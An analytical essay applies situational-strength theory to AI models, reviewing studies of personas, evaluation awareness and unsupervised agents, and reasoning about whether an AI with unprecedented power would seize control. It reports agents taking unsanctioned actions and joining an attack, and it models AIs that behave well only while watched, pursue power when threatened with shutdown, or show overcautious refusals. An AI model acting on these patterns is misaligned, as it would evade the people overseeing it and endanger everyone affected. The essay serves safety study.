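A model's situation consists of what it receives and what it can do, including the system prompt (standing instructions a company gives the model before a conversation starts), the user's request, earlier messages, available tools and any monitoring. Most facets of situational strength apply easily to models. For a support chatbot, a detailed script provides high clarity. Consistency is low if the script requires refunds for every unhappy customer but also forbids refunds. A filter that blocks certain replies is a constraint.

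Consequences are harder to apply to language models. An operator can retrain a model or shut it down, but that prospect restrains the model only if it affects the model's behavior. Training may have rewarded careful behavior when certain cues were present, so the same cues may produce careful behavior later, whether or not the model fears anything.

### Salespeople, customers and chat partners

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing situational strength itself. They assigned OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a personality, a role and a style, then had it hold ten-turn conversations with another AI agent. The personality was either unspecified or high in one of the Big Five traits. The role was a chat partner with no particular task, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. The style was unspecified,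 emotional or rational.

The experiment included 20 English conversations for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 in total. The same number of conversations in Japanese produced broadly similar results. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how strongly GPT-5.2's words expressed each trait on a scale from 1 to 5.

A salesperson has a goal and a customary way of behaving, so this role is a stronger situation than a casual chat. If Mischel's theory applies, the personalities should look more alike in the sales role. Nagao and colleagues plotted the average personality profiles on a map that placed similar profiles close together. The salespeople formed a fairly tight cluster, except for the one instructed to be neurotic. The researchers do not describe a similar cluster for the chat partners or the customers.

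We would expect this pattern, but the map was exploratory, and Nagao and colleagues did not test whether the salespeople's profiles were significantly closer together than the others. If nearly all salespeople sound conscientious, the cluster could also partly reflect scores bunching at the top of the five-point scale.

For each trait, the main statistical analysis compared conversations in which GPT-5.2 was instructed to be high in the trait with conversations in which it had no assigned personality. The table shows the estimated share of the variance in ratings that came from the instruction, the role, and their interaction.

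| Rated trait | Personality instruction | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25.4% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Extraversion | 29.1% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 5.3% | 7.7% | 1.9% (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Openness and conscientiousness have sizable interactions, while extraversion has none. If strong roles generally suppressed personality, we would expect an interaction for every trait. The percentages also don't show whether an instruction had a weaker or stronger effect in the shop, so they can't confirm what the map suggests.

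Shares of variance also don't measure how much an instruction's effect changed. The instruction to be open accounted for 73 percent of the variance in openness when GPT-5.2 only chatted and its style varied, but 25 percent when its role varied. The instruction might have changed GPT-5.2's words just as much in both cases, because the roles added variation of their own, which would lower the instruction's share.

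Another result fits the theory better. When GPT-5.2 had instructions to be conscientious, adding an emotional style made it sound less conscientious in casual chats but not when it played a salesperson or a customer. The shop roles seem to have kept the added instruction from changing its behavior.

The results for neuroticism reveal a problem with using personas to study traits. In the casual chats, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum for neuroticism in all 60 conversations in which it was told to be neurotic, whatever its style. Anxious people are not equally anxious in every conversation, so a model that sounds as anxious as possible every time looks more like it is following a clear order. "You are anxious" and "you are a salesperson" are both instructions in a prompt. Combining them may therefore test which instruction the model follows, rather than how a disposition holds up under pressure.

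The ratings also come from only one model, Gemini. When OpenAI's o3-mini rated the same English conversations, its scores correlated 0.90 with Gemini's for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No people rated the conversations.

### Contexts that differ in more than strength

Two other studies show that context matters, but they don't show that the strength of the situation does. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) instructed a model to be high or low in one trait and had it talk with a second agent that had no assigned personality. The pair made small talk, argued about a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a museum fire, or discussed the second agent's troubles.

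An AI judge found the largest differences between high and low personas in the small talk and the museum task, and smaller ones in the refund dispute and the conversations about troubles. Small talk is a weak situation, so the large difference there fits Mischel's view, but the museum task has a definite goal and rules for reaching it. Han and colleagues chose the tasks to differ in emotion, social goal and cooperation, and did not rate how strong each situation was.

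The results also depend on the measure. The judge's ratings showed relatively little personality in the refund dispute, yet agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 percent of their refund by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10 percent for most of the conversation. In a dispute over money, an agreeable buyer can make concessions even if their language is as tense as anyone else's.

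The rate of agreement between the two sides is a less sensitive measure. Across the ten personas, it averaged 7 percent in the refund disputes and 65 percent in the museum task. The variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is about 0.07 in the disputes and 0.23 in the museum task, so personas had much less room to differ in the disputes. In the museum task, extraverted agents reached agreement 80 percent of the time and introverted ones 40 percent. All the rates are multiples of ten, so there may have been only ten conversations per persona. In that case, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six.

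Han and colleagues also cite Reusens and colleagues, who found that models kept to an assigned persona more consistently in structured tasks than in open conversation. This finding is compatible with Mischel's theory if structure makes each persona steadier and different personas more alike. But steadier personas could also be easier to tell apart.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire instead of conversations. Before giving each model the questionnaire, they told it that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as a marriage or a divorce. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, along with two software frameworks for building agents. Newer models have since overtaken all four of these models.

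When told it was divorced, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. The effect sizes for Claude are uncertain because the text reports drops of more than 12 points in conscientiousness and agreeableness after a divorce, but a table of average effects shows Claude close to human levels.

The agent framework AutoGen, running on GPT-4o-mini, reacted far more strongly than GPT-4o-mini alone. In several places its conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points, compared with about 2 for the model alone. The software around a model is therefore part of its situation, and an evaluation of the bare model may not predict well how an agent built on it will behave.

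One result looks like restricted variance. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini high or low levels of each trait in advance. Before any event, its extraversion score averaged 52.5 with the high setting and 20.9 with the low one. After a divorce, the high score fell by 3.3 points and the low one rose by 0.7, which narrowed the gap by about an eighth. For neuroticism, the gap narrowed by about a fifth. But the lowest possible score is 12, and the model with low neuroticism started at 13.5. It could hardly score any lower, so the scale alone could have brought the scores closer together.

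Going through a divorce and being in a bar aren't strong situations in Mischel's sense, because they don't make clear what a person ought to do. A divorce may still make the person sad or angry.

### What models report and what they do

The questionnaire scores matter for Mischel's theory only if they predict behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models and four tasks. The tasks measured risk taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence in an answer, and implicit bias in sorting words.

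Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model with 54 combinations of settings and prompts and looked for correlations within each model. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

Questions about a model's attitudes and intentions toward a particular behavior, such as turning over cards carefully, predicted that behavior better than questions about whether the model was cautious in general. The table shows how well the answers predicted behavior when the questions and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones. The last column shows how closely the behavior matched across the two setups.

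| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest example of how a correlation can mislead. A model's answers predicted whether it would give in only while those answers were still in the conversation. The questions had become part of the situation and influenced what the model did next. A researcher who saw only the correlation of 0.47 might have concluded that the model had a stable tendency to give in or stand firm.

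Implicit bias hardly depended on the preceding questions. It was about as stable as a disposition can be, and probably comes from training. The negative correlation means that models expressing a stronger intention to sort words without bias tended to show more bias.

Personas made models' answers about themselves more varied and more consistent between conversations, but did not generally make those answers better at predicting behavior. When answers and behavior were measured in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, had an overall correlation between them that was clearly above zero.

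Kocielnik and colleagues did not test Mischel's claim directly, because they did not compare strong and weak situations. Their study does show that a direct test should record what models do and measure the disposition in a separate conversation.

### Changing a disposition from the inside

A researcher can also change a model's dispositions without telling it anything. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *From Representations to Behaviors* with an eight-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at once.

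To find features related to a trait, the researchers gave the model pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite reactions. For agreeableness, one reaction might be to comfort a colleague who has made a mistake, and the other to mock him. The researchers selected features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. They then added each feature to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model wrote answers, and kept the features that changed the answers in the expected way.

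They chose one feature for each trait and tested it on a separate set of everyday situations where a user asks for advice. The table shows how often the model chose the option typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature subtracted | Model unchanged | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
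| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The effect was substantial for extraversion and neuroticism and close to zero for openness. At least 94 percent of the answers remained usable, so the model was still responding to the situations. With a cruder method, adding neuroticism left only 14 percent of answers usable.

Adding the extraversion feature is a better stand-in for a trait than a persona is, because it changes the disposition while every word of the situation stays the same. Researchers could test Mischel's claim cleanly by adding the same amount of it in a free chat, a sales conversation and a call with a fixed script, after independent raters had judged how strong each situation was. If the theory holds for models, the feature should change behavior most in the free chat and least in the scripted call. Zhang and colleagues used many situations but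 did not vary how strong they were, so their study shows only that one internal change can affect behavior across situations.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, studied neurons, the small units that make up a model, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models opposite personality instructions and asked them questions on 30 topics. They counted a neuron as related to a trait if the instructions changed how often it was active by more than 10 percentage points. Different neurons met this standard on different topics. On a map of the neurons' activity, the two topics furthest apart within one trait were about as far apart as different traits were.

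The finding fits trait activation better than situational strength, because the topics differ in subject, not in how firmly they prescribe an answer. It also seems to matter little in practice. When Wei and colleagues adjusted neurons according to the topic, the models scored an average of 9.59 out of 10 for expressing the intended personality, compared with 9.43 for a similar method that ignored topics.

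This could be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single feature worked in many situations. The two studies used different models and looked at different units, and a feature can combine the activity of many neurons. A model might have a general tendency toward anxiety but express it through partly different neurons depending on whether the subject is work or family.

### Conversations without a task

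So far the models have had a role, a question or a job to do. Their situation is much weaker when they have none of these. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, a report on testing published with the model in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other freely. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the model received only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another copy of itself.

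According to Anthropic, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 percent of these conversations. They then tended to express profuse gratitude and use increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations settle into from different starting points. It also appeared in about 13 percent of longer tests in which the models had a specific task or role. The lower figure suggests that a task suppressed the tendency, as the theory predicts, although the two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing.

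Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with seven models. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!", and were allowed to explore whatever they liked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged which of six phases the conversation had reached. The last two phases counted as spiritual bliss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Excluding Haiku, 21 of the models' 30 conversations ended in bliss. The four models that usually reached it had only 20 of these conversations, so at least one of the 21 came from Grok 4.3 or GPT-4.1 nano.

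Knowing which model was talking would therefore have been enough to predict most of the outcomes. We would expect this if dispositions show in weak situations, and here the dispositions belong to the models themselves, not to assigned personas. The developer alone doesn't determine them, since Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku behaved differently. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not compare how often each model reached the state with and without a task, so they could not show that the differences between models shrink in stronger situations.

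The four models that reached the bliss state also came from four different companies. A weak situation lets models behave differently, but they may still behave alike if learning from similar text gave them similar inclinations. Nearly all of Milgram's participants likewise gave mild shocks when they could choose the level.

The conversations also became stronger situations as they went on, because each message was a cue for the next. Suppose each message keeps 90 percent of the spiritual tone of the one before it, and the model adds 1 unit of its own. The tone reaches 6.5 units after ten messages and eventually levels off at 10. If the model adds only 0.2 units, the tone levels off at 2. A difference too small to notice in a single reply therefore becomes obvious in a long exchange. By the end, most of the pressure on the model comes from what the two copies have already written.

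That pressure can carry over to other tasks. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed the finished conversations in front of harmful requests and found that every model with room to improve responded safely more often than before. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may not have been the reason. But Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after the conversations.

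Single agents can also settle into habits when nobody gives them a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) let agents run continuously with a memory and no assigned goal. Each agent either built projects, investigated its own workings, or developed philosophical ideas.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with access to computer systems took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. These totals don't show which model is more prone to such actions, because they don't account for how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several actions. The same month, the evaluation organization METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so agents in one setting did not all act alike.

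If those agents ran on the same model, the split came from differences between runs and between the messages each agent had seen. Mischel's theory barely covers identical copies that diverge because of chance or an early message.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Some of the tests companies run on models before release are meant to show how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. A tester might give an agent access to a company's email, including private messages, without mentioning any monitoring. This is nominally a weak situation with a clear opportunity for misconduct, but it may be much stronger in practice if the model detects that it is being tested.

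Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. The clues can be small, such as an implausible company name or incriminating evidence that turns up too conveniently. A model that notices them may also infer what behavior the testers hope to see. If its training rewarded good behavior in similar settings, the clues may be enough to produce that behavior even though the tester has removed the visible supervisor.

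Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, it will misbehave in 4.8 percent of all the tests. A second model that misbehaves in 4.8 percent of tasks, whether or not it takes them to be tests, will get the same result. But if both models go into real use and the first mistakes 5 percent of its real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in about 19 percent of its tasks, about four times as often as the second. The tests hid this difference between the models, as a strong situation hides differences between people.

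Models can recognize many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. If one item of each kind were picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models were better at spotting tests in which an agent carried out a task than chat-only tests.

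These figures measure what models could do when asked to look for tests, not how often they notice a test without prompting or whether noticing changes their behavior. Counting how often a model mentions being in a test only partly solves this problem, because a model can respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehavior then increased in some evaluations, according to the model's September 2025 system card. This suggests that recognizing tests had made the model behave better, although the suppression can also disrupt other things. Both sets of measurements are from 2025, and more capable models may recognize tests more often.

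Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. A model that believes a computer network is simulated has less reason to avoid damaging it, because it thinks no one else will be affected. It may also infer that the testers want to see how far it can get. Both beliefs make it more likely to behave in the way the test is meant to detect, and it can cause real damage if the network is not a simulation.

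Testers therefore need to find out whether a model classifies its situation as a test and, if so, as what kind. They could run the same task, with identical tools and opportunities, in versions that look like real use, a safety test and a hacking exercise. If the model behaves well only in the version that looks like a safety test, signs of supervision probably account for much of its good behavior.

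## Whether an AI with unprecedented power would be in a weak situation

In all of those tests, people could still switch the model off. Suppose instead that an AI controlled, or could take control of, a country's weapons, power grid and data centers, and that nobody could reliably stop it. It might have seized control, or people might have given it control one job at a time because it did each job better. No AI has this much power today, so any conclusion about one is an extrapolation from people and weaker systems.

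The argument that dispositions would govern such an AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a situation puts little pressure on an agent, the agent's dispositions largely decide what it does.
2. An AI that nobody could stop would be under little pressure.
3. Its dispositions would therefore largely decide what it did.

The premise that traits largely govern behavior in weak situations comes from Mischel, but "largely" overstates the evidence on people, since conscientiousness explains little of the variation in performance even in loosely structured jobs. Mischel was also comparing many people in the same situation, while there might be only one AI with unprecedented power. If so, the useful comparison is between that AI and the others that developers could have built instead.

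AI dispositions could differ a great deal. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) compare AI companies to an employer who hires the whole future workforce and can choose from a wider range of personalities than people have ever had. If the range is that wide, an AI's dispositions could matter more than a human ruler's, even if both faced equally weak constraints.

### Scoring the position

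The second premise is easier to judge one facet at a time. The table has two rows for consequences because harm to other people restrains an agent only if it cares about them.

| Facet | The AI's position | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Rules against seizing control may be plain, but few instructions cover what to do with it | Mixed |
| Consistency | Developers, users, courts and governments may want different things | Low |
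| Constraints | Nobody can reliably stop the AI | Very low |
| Consequences for the AI | It has little to lose if its control is secure and a lot to lose if rivals can still defeat it | Low to very high |
| Consequences for others | Its choices could affect everyone alive | Very high |

Instructions are probably clearest about the worst acts. In the 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that sabotage, harming people and taking over the world would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions. But a clear rule has limited force when nobody can enforce it, as with the bank clerk alone with an open safe.

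Clear rules can also leave gaps. In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general planning a coup tells an AI to build a new regiment of AIs that are loyal only to him and can break the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but no rule forbids it from building AIs that don't, so it does what he asks.

Constraints on an AI with unprecedented power are very weak by definition, so the second premise depends mostly on what the AI stands to gain or lose. A single score for the whole position would hide this.

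### Two readings of good conduct

Suppose the AI has behaved well for years before it gains this power. On a hopeful reading, it behaved well because training gave it good dispositions, and these will show more freely once nobody can give it orders. Pressure suppressed good dispositions in Milgram's laboratory, whereas an AI that no one can command can refuse to help a dictator. Carlsmith gives this reading some support in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), where he observes that fairly simple training has produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to unfamiliar situations. He thinks people who treat each case of bad behavior as evidence that AI is dangerous should also learn from the good cases.

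One worry is that the AI behaved well because people were watching and could retrain it or shut it down. If so, its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do without that oversight.

A developer might also have trained a model to play a convincing character without giving it that character's dispositions. Consider two hospital volunteers who are equally kind to patients all year, one because she cares about them and the other because he needs a reference for medical school. They start to behave differently when being kind requires a greater sacrifice than the reference is worth to him. A model might likewise acquire goals while it practices on huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems, and play its friendly persona only because that serves those goals. Staying in character might not seriously conflict with them until it meant giving up control of the world.

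This is only a possibility. It assumes that training on problems produces goals that persist beyond those problems, and that the persona affects the model's behavior only as a means to those goals. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its usual restrictions, show that a persona can be fragile, but not that hidden goals lie underneath it.

Harold Kelley's discounting principle, a rule from social psychology, helps in choosing between the two readings. It holds that observers should not attribute behavior to a disposition when the situation offers another plausible explanation. For example, if a balloon rises on a windy day, the wind may be lifting it, so an observer can't conclude that it contains helium. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) traces the rule to work by Edward Jones and Keith Davis in 1965 and Kelley in 1967.

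People often break this rule. In 1967, Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students learned that a debate coach had assigned the writer a side, yet they still tended to think the writer believed what the essay said. They drew this conclusion much less strongly than students who thought the writer had chosen freely, but they had no logical reason to draw it at all. Gilbert and Malone report that researchers have found the same error in scores of experiments.

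People who work with a polite and obedient AI every day are likely to make this mistake too, especially since they rarely see the training and monitoring behind its behavior. By the discounting principle, good conduct under strong supervision is weak evidence of whether the AI is good or bad. The principle also applies to bad conduct. If testers tell a model to pursue a goal no matter what and leave misbehavior as the only way to do so, misbehaving then is weaker evidence of its dispositions than the same act would be if nothing had prompted it.

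### What a good record is worth

How much a good record should reassure us depends on how likely a badly disposed AI would be to produce the same record. Call an AI well disposed if it would not take or abuse control, and suppose we start out 80 percent sure that a particular AI is well disposed. The odds are then 4 to 1. Suppose also that a well-disposed AI always complies with its instructions. If an ill-disposed one would have produced the same record with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives

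new odds = 4 / *q*

| What we observe | *q* | Chance that the AI is well disposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 80% |
| 100 compliant acts under supervision, if an ill-disposed AI complies 99% of the time | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 | 92% |
| 100 compliant acts under supervision, if an ill-disposed AI always complies when watched | 1 | 80% |
| One compliant act in a setting the AI takes to be unsupervised, if an ill-disposed AI complies 30% of the time | 0.30 | 93% |

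One act in the weak situation gives slightly more evidence about an AI's disposition than 100 acts in the strong one. If an ill-disposed AI never misbehaves while people are watching, even a million supervised acts give no evidence about whether an AI is ill-disposed.

The second row assumes that an ill-disposed AI has an independent 1 percent chance of slipping on each act. Real acts by one AI probably aren't independent. Suppose that half of all ill-disposed AIs slip 1 percent of the time and the other half never slip when watched. The 100 acts then raise our confidence only to 85 percent, and no number of further acts could raise it above 89 percent, because even a long record would rule out only the AIs that sometimes slip.

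In the last row, we assume that the AI believes it is unsupervised. If there is a 50 percent chance that an ill-disposed AI recognizes the test and complies for that reason, *q* rises from 0.30 to 0.65, and our confidence rises only to 86 percent.

It also assumes that the temptation is large enough. An ill-disposed AI that expects a much better opportunity later has good reason to pass up a small one now, since taking it could ruin its chance at the better one. It would then comply nearly every time, and *q* would be close to 1 even though nobody was watching.

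The table's model also simplifies by assuming that AIs come in just two kinds and that well-disposed ones never fail. Under those assumptions, a single failure would prove that an AI was ill disposed. If well-disposed AIs instead fail 0.1 percent of the time and ill-disposed ones 1 percent, a single failure lowers our confidence that the AI is well disposed from 80 to 29 percent. We also rarely know *q*, and two people who disagree about it can draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

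Finally, the calculation assumes that the AI keeps the same disposition when it gains power. If one in ten well-disposed AIs would change for the worse, a 93 percent chance of a good disposition beforehand becomes an 84 percent chance afterward.

### Rivals and the threat of shutdown

An AI that nobody can reliably stop may still face threats. Its operators might plan to replace it next month, or a rival company might be building an AI that could destroy it. Like an autocrat who fears a coup, such an AI can face weak constraints and severe consequences at the same time.

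Four features of an AI's motives matter most in Carlsmith's account of when an AI would "go rogue," meaning that it would seek power against its instructions:

- **Satisfaction** is how good the AI's best permitted option is by its own lights.
- **Inhibition** is its aversion to the acts needed to gain power.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt.
- **Ambition** is how much it wants what power would bring.

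A simple way to combine them is to let *S*, *I*, *F* and *A* stand for the four features, in that order, and *p* for the chance that an attempt succeeds. The AI tries to take control if

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *F* is 30, *I* is 3 and *S* is 2. The AI behaves well as long as its chance of success, *p*, is below about 88 percent, mostly because it wants to avoid failing. As its power grows and *p* approaches 1, the failure term approaches zero, and only inhibition and satisfaction still count against an attempt. A second AI with an inhibition of 9 would behave the same way under supervision, but it would refuse even if it were certain to succeed. An observer who had seen the first AI only while people could stop it might have mistaken its caution for good character.

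So far this is what Mischel would predict, because the difference between the two AIs shows when the outside pressure disappears. But suppose the operators announce a plan to shut both AIs down, which lowers *S* from 2 to −8. The threat pushes both AIs toward trying to take control. The first will try if its chance of success is above 63 percent, and the second, which would not have tried under any circumstances before, will try if its chance is above 78 percent.

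This is a strong situation that pushes AIs toward dangerous behavior. AIs with different goals might all seize control, because most long-term goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. Their differences would then show mainly in how they used that power.

Whether a threat has this effect also depends on the AI's dispositions. A shutdown matters to an AI with an unfinished goal but may not matter at all to one that only answers the question in front of it. Carlsmith argues that the dangerous kind of ambition arises mostly from long-term goals, and that developers can avoid giving such goals to many AIs. Companies will want some AIs to pursue results over several years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that tries to shape the whole future.

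The formula also makes restraint look like something a large enough threat can always outweigh. An AI might instead refuse any act that breaks a rule, without adding up gains and losses. Carlsmith hopes for something close to this, but he expects any such rule to need a finite weight. An AI with an absolute ban on lying, for example, could become useless because it spent all its effort avoiding the slightest chance of saying something false.

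### Contested power and secure power

If danger makes powerful agents behave badly, one with nothing to fear might behave better. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a version of this claim on the forum LessWrong, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*. They discussed a person who controls an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, rather than an AI that holds power itself. But their disagreement was about how complete security affects whoever has it.

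Seth Herd argues that competition for power corrupts people, while secure power "probably purifies" them. In his view, past rulers were never secure, because a ruler who lost power could also lose his life and his family. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, honest advice whenever he asked for it, and so much wealth that generosity would cost him almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so he expects most of them to use such power well and to improve over time. Considering the people most likely to gain control, he puts the risk of getting a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 percent, but stresses his uncertainty.

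His claim combines two of the three hypotheses about power, because secure power would both reveal people's mild kindness and make them kinder. The first part is easier to defend, since even slight kindness is enough when generosity requires little sacrifice. If giving up one unit brings other people 1,000, a ruler needs to care about them only a thousandth as much as about himself to do it.

An AI might not care about people at all. Herd's argument starts from human nature, in which some sympathy for others is normal, and there is no comparable record for AIs. If an AI gives people's welfare exactly zero weight, it has no reason to be generous, even when generosity would take very few of its resources. If it also has a use for the land and energy that people need, then once it is secure, it has no reason left to leave them alone.

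His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, thinks Herd is wrong about people too. His main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his rule in the Congo was horrific, a difference cousin_it attributes to how much power Leopold had over each people. The example is good evidence that constraints matter. It is weaker evidence about secure power, because Leopold also profited from the Congo, and Herd is describing a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects and so has no reason to exploit them. But such a ruler also has no reason to keep them, and cousin_it answers the objection by pointing to Native Americans, whose labor the early United States didn't need either.

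One reader objected that comfort makes people complacent, since moral progress often comes from hardship and unwelcome surprises that a perfectly safe ruler could avoid. The same reader doubted that a three-year-old with unlimited power, who never faced a challenge without asking for one, would grow into a good adult. Another pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this was a real concern but thought it a much milder pressure than the fear of torture.

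The reply most relevant to dispositions came from a reader of Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, who called the argument wishful thinking. Herd had stressed that powerful people seldom hurt others out of pure sadism and usually did so to gain something, such as wealth. The reader answered that good people are the ones who don't hurt others even when they would benefit from it. Herd responded that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything.

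The reader is right about what past cruelty reveals, but Herd may still be right about what such a ruler would do. Someone who steals only when poor has a weak disposition to honesty, but will probably not steal after winning a fortune. But a fortune satisfies only some wants. A ruler who wants admiration, or wants everyone to share his religion, will still find other people in his way. An AI might have a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy.

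Power is also usually contested before it is secure, and Herd himself thinks that competition makes people worse and favors bad people. An AI that had to defeat rivals would go through this dangerous phase first, and it might do irreversible harm before it had any chance to become generous. Even after defeating them, it might not know that it was safe, since it could never be sure that nobody was secretly building a competitor. The debate includes arguments and historical examples, but no measurements of how people behave when their power is secure and when it is insecure.

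### Rules that an AI carries with it

A driver who stops at a red light in an empty desert has no police or other traffic to worry about. Years of driving have made stopping a habit, and the habit constrains the driver much as police would. Developers hope to do something similar by training an AI to keep following rules when nobody can enforce them.

Carlsmith describes trained limits of this kind as restrictions that work through an AI's motives instead of its surroundings, and compares them to chains and cages. In Mischel's terms they are still dispositions, because they belong to the AI. But they can have the effect of a strong situation: by ruling out some actions, they make different AIs with the same training behave alike. They also stay with the AI wherever it is used, unlike a filter on its replies.

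The distinction matters when people describe an AI's character. MacAskill and Davidson define character as stable tendencies that shape how an agent handles ethically significant choices, but they include the system prompt and any filters as well as the model. That makes sense for an AI in ordinary use, because users interact with all of these together. An AI that controlled its own computers could remove the prompt and the filters, leaving only what training had built into the model.

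Rules trained into an AI can fail in ways that physical walls don't. One reason is that an AI with a goal will tend to look for whatever the rules allow. If it can't lie, it may find a way to take control without lying. The more routes to power it has, the more likely it is that at least one gets past the rules. Suppose three rules each independently block 90 percent of routes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. An AI with ten routes probably has none left, while an AI with 100,000 has about 100. The same rules could therefore hold while an AI is weak and fail once it is powerful, even if its commitment to them never changed.

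A rule may also carry too little weight, or cover the AI's own acts but not those of AIs it builds. And it may lose its meaning if the AI comes to think about the world in very different terms from those in which it learned the rule.

Still, such rules may be easier to get right than good values in general. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with a mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would remake the world into something worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, and that a world optimized hard for slightly wrong values could be roughly worthless. But he argues that an AI doesn't need values good enough to run the world if it reliably declines to do so.

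He illustrates this with "schmonesty," an imaginary motive that leads to honest behavior in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. An AI with this motive is not honest in the human sense, but it is safe if schmonesty also prevents deception in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, software that recognizes cats makes mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough for most uses.

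The argument succeeds against the claim that strange motives guarantee disaster. It is less reassuring about an AI with unprecedented power, because that AI may get many opportunities to take control, and one failure could be enough to cause disaster. An AI that refuses each opportunity 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of refusing 100 in a row, if the opportunities are independent. To have a 99 percent chance of refusing all 100, it would need to be about 99.99 percent reliable each time. Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher than for pictures of cats. He also says that strange motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict, and that relying on them in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, though he says he was speaking only for himself.

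### Whether power would change the AI

Even if an AI has good dispositions and firm rules, gaining power could alter them. Carlsmith considers several ways this might happen. Power might corrupt an AI as it is said to corrupt people, new options might expose existing weaknesses, or the AI might reflect on its values and reach unexpected conclusions.

A model doesn't change in quite the way a person does, because its internal settings stay the same however much power it has, unless someone trains it further. But its memory and surroundings can change what it does, as they did when two copies of one model drifted into spiritual language. An AI in control of many institutions might get most of its information from copies of itself, which would probably share its mistakes. Unlike a human ruler, it could also retrain itself.

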